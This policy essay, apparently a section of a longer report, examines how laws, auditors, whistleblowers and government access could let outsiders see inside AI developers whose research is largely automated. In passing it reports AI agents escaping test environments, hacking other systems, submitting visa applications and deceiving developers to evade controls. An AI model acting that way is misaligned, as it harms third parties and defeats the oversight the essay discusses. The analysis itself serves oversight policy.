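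In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee by the end of 2040, up from $14.2 million. This is the closest thing to a forecast of how few people might run a developer. At that ratio, a company worth $1 trillion would have about 31,000 employees, so these experts apparently didn't expect leading developers to shrink to a few dozen people. However, the figure doesn't separate researchers from sales staff.

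AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect employees in AI, is inviting staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey on whistleblowing, covering what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

AIWI's earlier research suggests that many insiders are poorly prepared to report a problem. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, most insiders at frontier developers didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half of the respondents weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. A large staff can compensate for this much better than a small one. If each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report would be 99.3% with 500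 insiders and 18.2% with 20. If half of the insiders never reported anything, those chances would fall to 92% and 9.6%.

Some insiders also distrust the official whistleblowing channels. In *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider said they felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Field proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, hold regular confidential interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Those interviews could cover questions that surveys have missed, provided the researchers still knew what their companies' AI agents were doing.

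## What law and official access let outsiders see

Besides interviewing researchers in confidence, governments can demand reports, test models or send in auditors. These powers would still work at a nearly automated company if officials could use them without an employee telling them where to look. By December 2026 several governments had such powers, but most of them cover a model's release better than its use inside the company.

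### California and New York

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also publish a report on each new model, but only once they make it available to others, so a developer could train three generations of a research model for its own use without publishing a report on any of them.

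State officials learn slightly more. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require the summary to say how much of the research AI does or how many people check it, so a company that went from 4,000 researchers to 40 would not have to mention the change.

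AI agents could write these summaries, so a company with hardly any staff would still file them, but the state would have little basis for believing them. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can sue over them, but evidence that a statement is false would probably have to come from an employee. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its logs for incidents.

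Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of incident in the definition must involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if catastrophic risk materially increases. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who introduced the law, calls this omission a mistake. The public can't obtain individual incident reports or internal-use summaries through a records request. From January 2027 the state will produce an annual report that anonymises and combines incident details.

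New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI waited at least 29 days after identifying the Medicare breach to tell the Australian agency. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, California's limit would have required a report within 15 days and New York's within 72 hours. Those reports would have gone to American state officials, who might not have told Australia.

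New York is also creating an office to enforce the act, and the companies will pay for it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that this office may add reporting requirements, so it could presumably ask for figures on automated research without a new law. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns at least 5% of them. That might reveal that someone had quietly bought control of a developer, but it wouldn't show whether someone was pressuring an executive. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million before the act took effect. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

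The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does, but its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside those roles who found a suspicious dataset would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. Even covered employees get SB 53's special protection only for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and not for telling a newspaper.

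If a developer gave most of its risk assessment to AI agents, it would have few covered employees left, since AI agents are not employees. Those few would know a lot, because they would approve the agents' assessments. They would also have a good chance in court, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

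### The European Union's research exemption

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and appoint independent experts to examine a model, through its source code if necessary. The Commission can use these powers without relying on employees to disclose information, but only if the act covers the model and the Commission knows it exists.

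Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers models that are still in testing. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing.

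The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If agents break into someone else's computer during a test, the Commission could argue that the test took place in the real world, and the companies could reply that they never meant to test anything there. If the companies win, a developer could keep its best research model exempt for years by not releasing it, and the act would not cover the models that matter most when AI production is nearly automated.

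### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, covers models in training as well as released ones, but it has no legal force. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that it asks of each company:

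- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

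The accord mainly strengthens internal oversight, because the auditors report to the board. Each company also hires its own auditor, and in older industries auditors who exposed a client's fraud often lost the client. Still, an outside auditor could keep working as the staff shrank, and would be one more person who knew what the company was doing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair, although the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

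The administration also wants companies to report incidents to it. In October its AI task force told them to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches and hacks, which could include many that California's definition misses. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

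### Testing models before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks but no authority to approve or block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

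Testers can learn what a model can do even if nobody at the company talks to them, so this kind of access would still work without insiders. It can also help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers get the model. But it comes late. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release and gives officials access only for the last 30 days, officials first see it after five months of research. If the company never releases the model, this arrangement never gives officials access.

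The public learns even less because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it reveals about internal use | Who receives it | With very few staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports | In force | Summaries of catastrophic risk, some incidents | State officials | Reports continue, but are harder to check |
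| SB 53 whistleblower rules | In force | Whatever a covered employee knows | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Few people left to protect |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | New York's new office | As for SB 53 reports |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force, research exemption disputed | Potentially the model and its documents | The Commission | Works for models the act covers and the Commission knows about |
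| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Whether controls work during training and use | The company's board | Auditors could still work if the company cooperates |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary, terms mostly secret | What a model can do shortly before release | Federal agencies | Works, but only for models headed for release |

### When the government uses its power

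The government has used other powers to stop a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both cases as part of what it calls a de facto licensing system, although the June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

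Export controls are usually meant to keep technology with military uses from foreign adversaries, and a model that is very good at breaking into computers fits that description. Anthropic itself had limited one model, Mythos, to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. A government that had to wait for a new law might act only after attackers had the model. But people outside the government and the company could hardly judge whether the danger justified withdrawing the models for 19 days.

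The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about how the government itself uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic might use its influence over its models to interfere with systems the military relied on. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because a developer that could secretly change the military's models would have a dangerous power, and voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a government that misuses force.

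Courts have ruled both ways in the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

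In both cases, the executive branch influenced Anthropic from outside, which is part of societal oversight, but neither case gave legislators, reporters or voters a better view of the company's research. Influence over a company can even conflict with visibility into it. Michael's department is in a legal fight with Anthropic, and he is also building the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its failures. A company may be less candid with officials who could use its reports against it, and officials who learn of a powerful internal model may want it for themselves.

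Giving the executive branch access therefore helps society only as far as others can check that branch. Legislators could receive the same reports, and judges could hear challenges to secret orders. The Pentagon case shows that courts can provide some of this check, but only because Anthropic was willing to sue. Pessimists argue that an automated company would be easier to seize, and for the same reason a few company executives with hardly any staff might give in quietly rather than sue.

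### Embedded auditors and compulsory figures

Two GovAI proposals, embedded auditors and mandatory reporting, would fill the largest gap in the state laws. Developers would have to report how much of their research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. A company that went from 4,000 researchers to 40 would find it much harder to hide the change from officials who received these figures and had auditors on site.

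The auditors' salaries would be a small expense. If a regulator stationed ten auditors at each of six companies, and each auditor cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $30 million a year. The companies would have more to lose from leaks, because the auditors would learn valuable secrets and might later work for a rival. Auditors who spend years in one company may also become too friendly with the people they oversee. The regulator could rotate them, but each new auditor would need months to learn how the company works, and fewer employees would be there to explain it.

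To check the companies' figures against their logs, the auditors would also need a lot of computing power and AI models they trusted. CSET has doubts about what new data can settle, but it thinks better access to such indicators would be useful.

GovAI also suggests requiring developers to do AI research in secure, isolated environments, such as networks without internet access. This would make incidents like the attack on Hugging Face less likely. But outsiders learned of that attack, and of the messages on the German wiki, because agents had reached the internet and left traces there. Isolation would remove this accidental source of information and so increase the need for auditors inside the developers.

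### Preparing to slow down

The Institute for Progress is more cautious. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose 23 measures that they think would be worthwhile even if automated research proves less dangerous than feared. They want Congress to pass laws on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to give CAISI, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That would pay for a serious staff of experts, but a search like the one OpenAI made of its own logs would use up the whole budget in less than six months, so CAISI would have to work mostly from samples.

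Another proposal is for government and industry to build a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify. This could eventually let an inspector confirm what a company's chips were doing without relying on the company's staff.

Fist and colleagues find the popular idea of "pacing" AI research too vague and suggest a conditional version. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or making automated research safer.

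The main drawback would be delaying whatever the restricted research might have produced, including new medicines. Fist and colleagues take that drawback seriously, and also note that the evidence for faster progress was mixed. In August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own measurements showed one. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before strengthens the case for preparing, though not necessarily for slowing down immediately.

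Someone would also have to decide when a company had crossed the threshold, and that person would have a lot of power over which developer got ahead. Fist and colleagues try to exclude policies that would create "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused", but their plan gives much of the work to the executive branch, including intelligence agencies, which would develop ways to monitor computing power on their own. Those agencies might disclose almost none of the large amount they learn to the public.

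### Requiring people in the process

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

Suppose a developer's agents could make thirty changes a day to the main training run, but a law requires three people to spend a day examining each one. The company would need about 90 reviewers. At $1 million each, they would cost $90 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. The delay would be a bigger problem than the expense. If each change depended on the result of the previous one, the company could make only one a day instead of thirty.

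In return, outsiders would gain 90 potential witnesses. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a problem that all of them could see, the chance of at least one report would be about 60%. But only three reviewers would see each change, so the chance that at least one of them reported a problem confined to that change would be about 3%. A rule on human involvement would therefore protect society better if it also required some people to follow the whole process.

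California's legislators are considering SB 27, a bill they received on 7 December 2026 that would regulate the pace of AI research. It would limit the share of computing power that developers can use for AI research, set a minimum share for safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. The government could change the limits over time, which would give officials great influence over every developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. He expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions, and says that a year earlier he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation.

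He supports a milder bill, AB 1, with fewer reservations, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Federal law could override either of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. A single federal rule would spare companies from following many different state rules, but a weak one could leave outsiders knowing less than they do now.

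### Sharing the strongest models

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful AI with several independent groups. If they did, a congressional committee could analyse incident reports with a model as good as the executive branch's, and a court could appoint an expert with the same tools.

A developer that spent $20 billion a year on computing and set aside 1% for outside overseers would give up $200 million worth of computing power a year. Security is a more serious objection than the cost. Each additional group with access is another target for spies and another possible source of misuse. Fist and colleagues cite research in which existing models designed working viral genomes, and they warn that defences against biological threats may not keep up.

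Overseers could use a model on the developer's own computers, with filters for dangerous requests, rather than receive a copy. But the developer might then read their questions or cut off a critic. If a government agency hosted the model, the executive might do the same. An independent body could host it for all overseers, provided it could protect the model from foreign spies. Even with access to the best model, overseers would learn little about a developer if they had no right to see its logs and training data.
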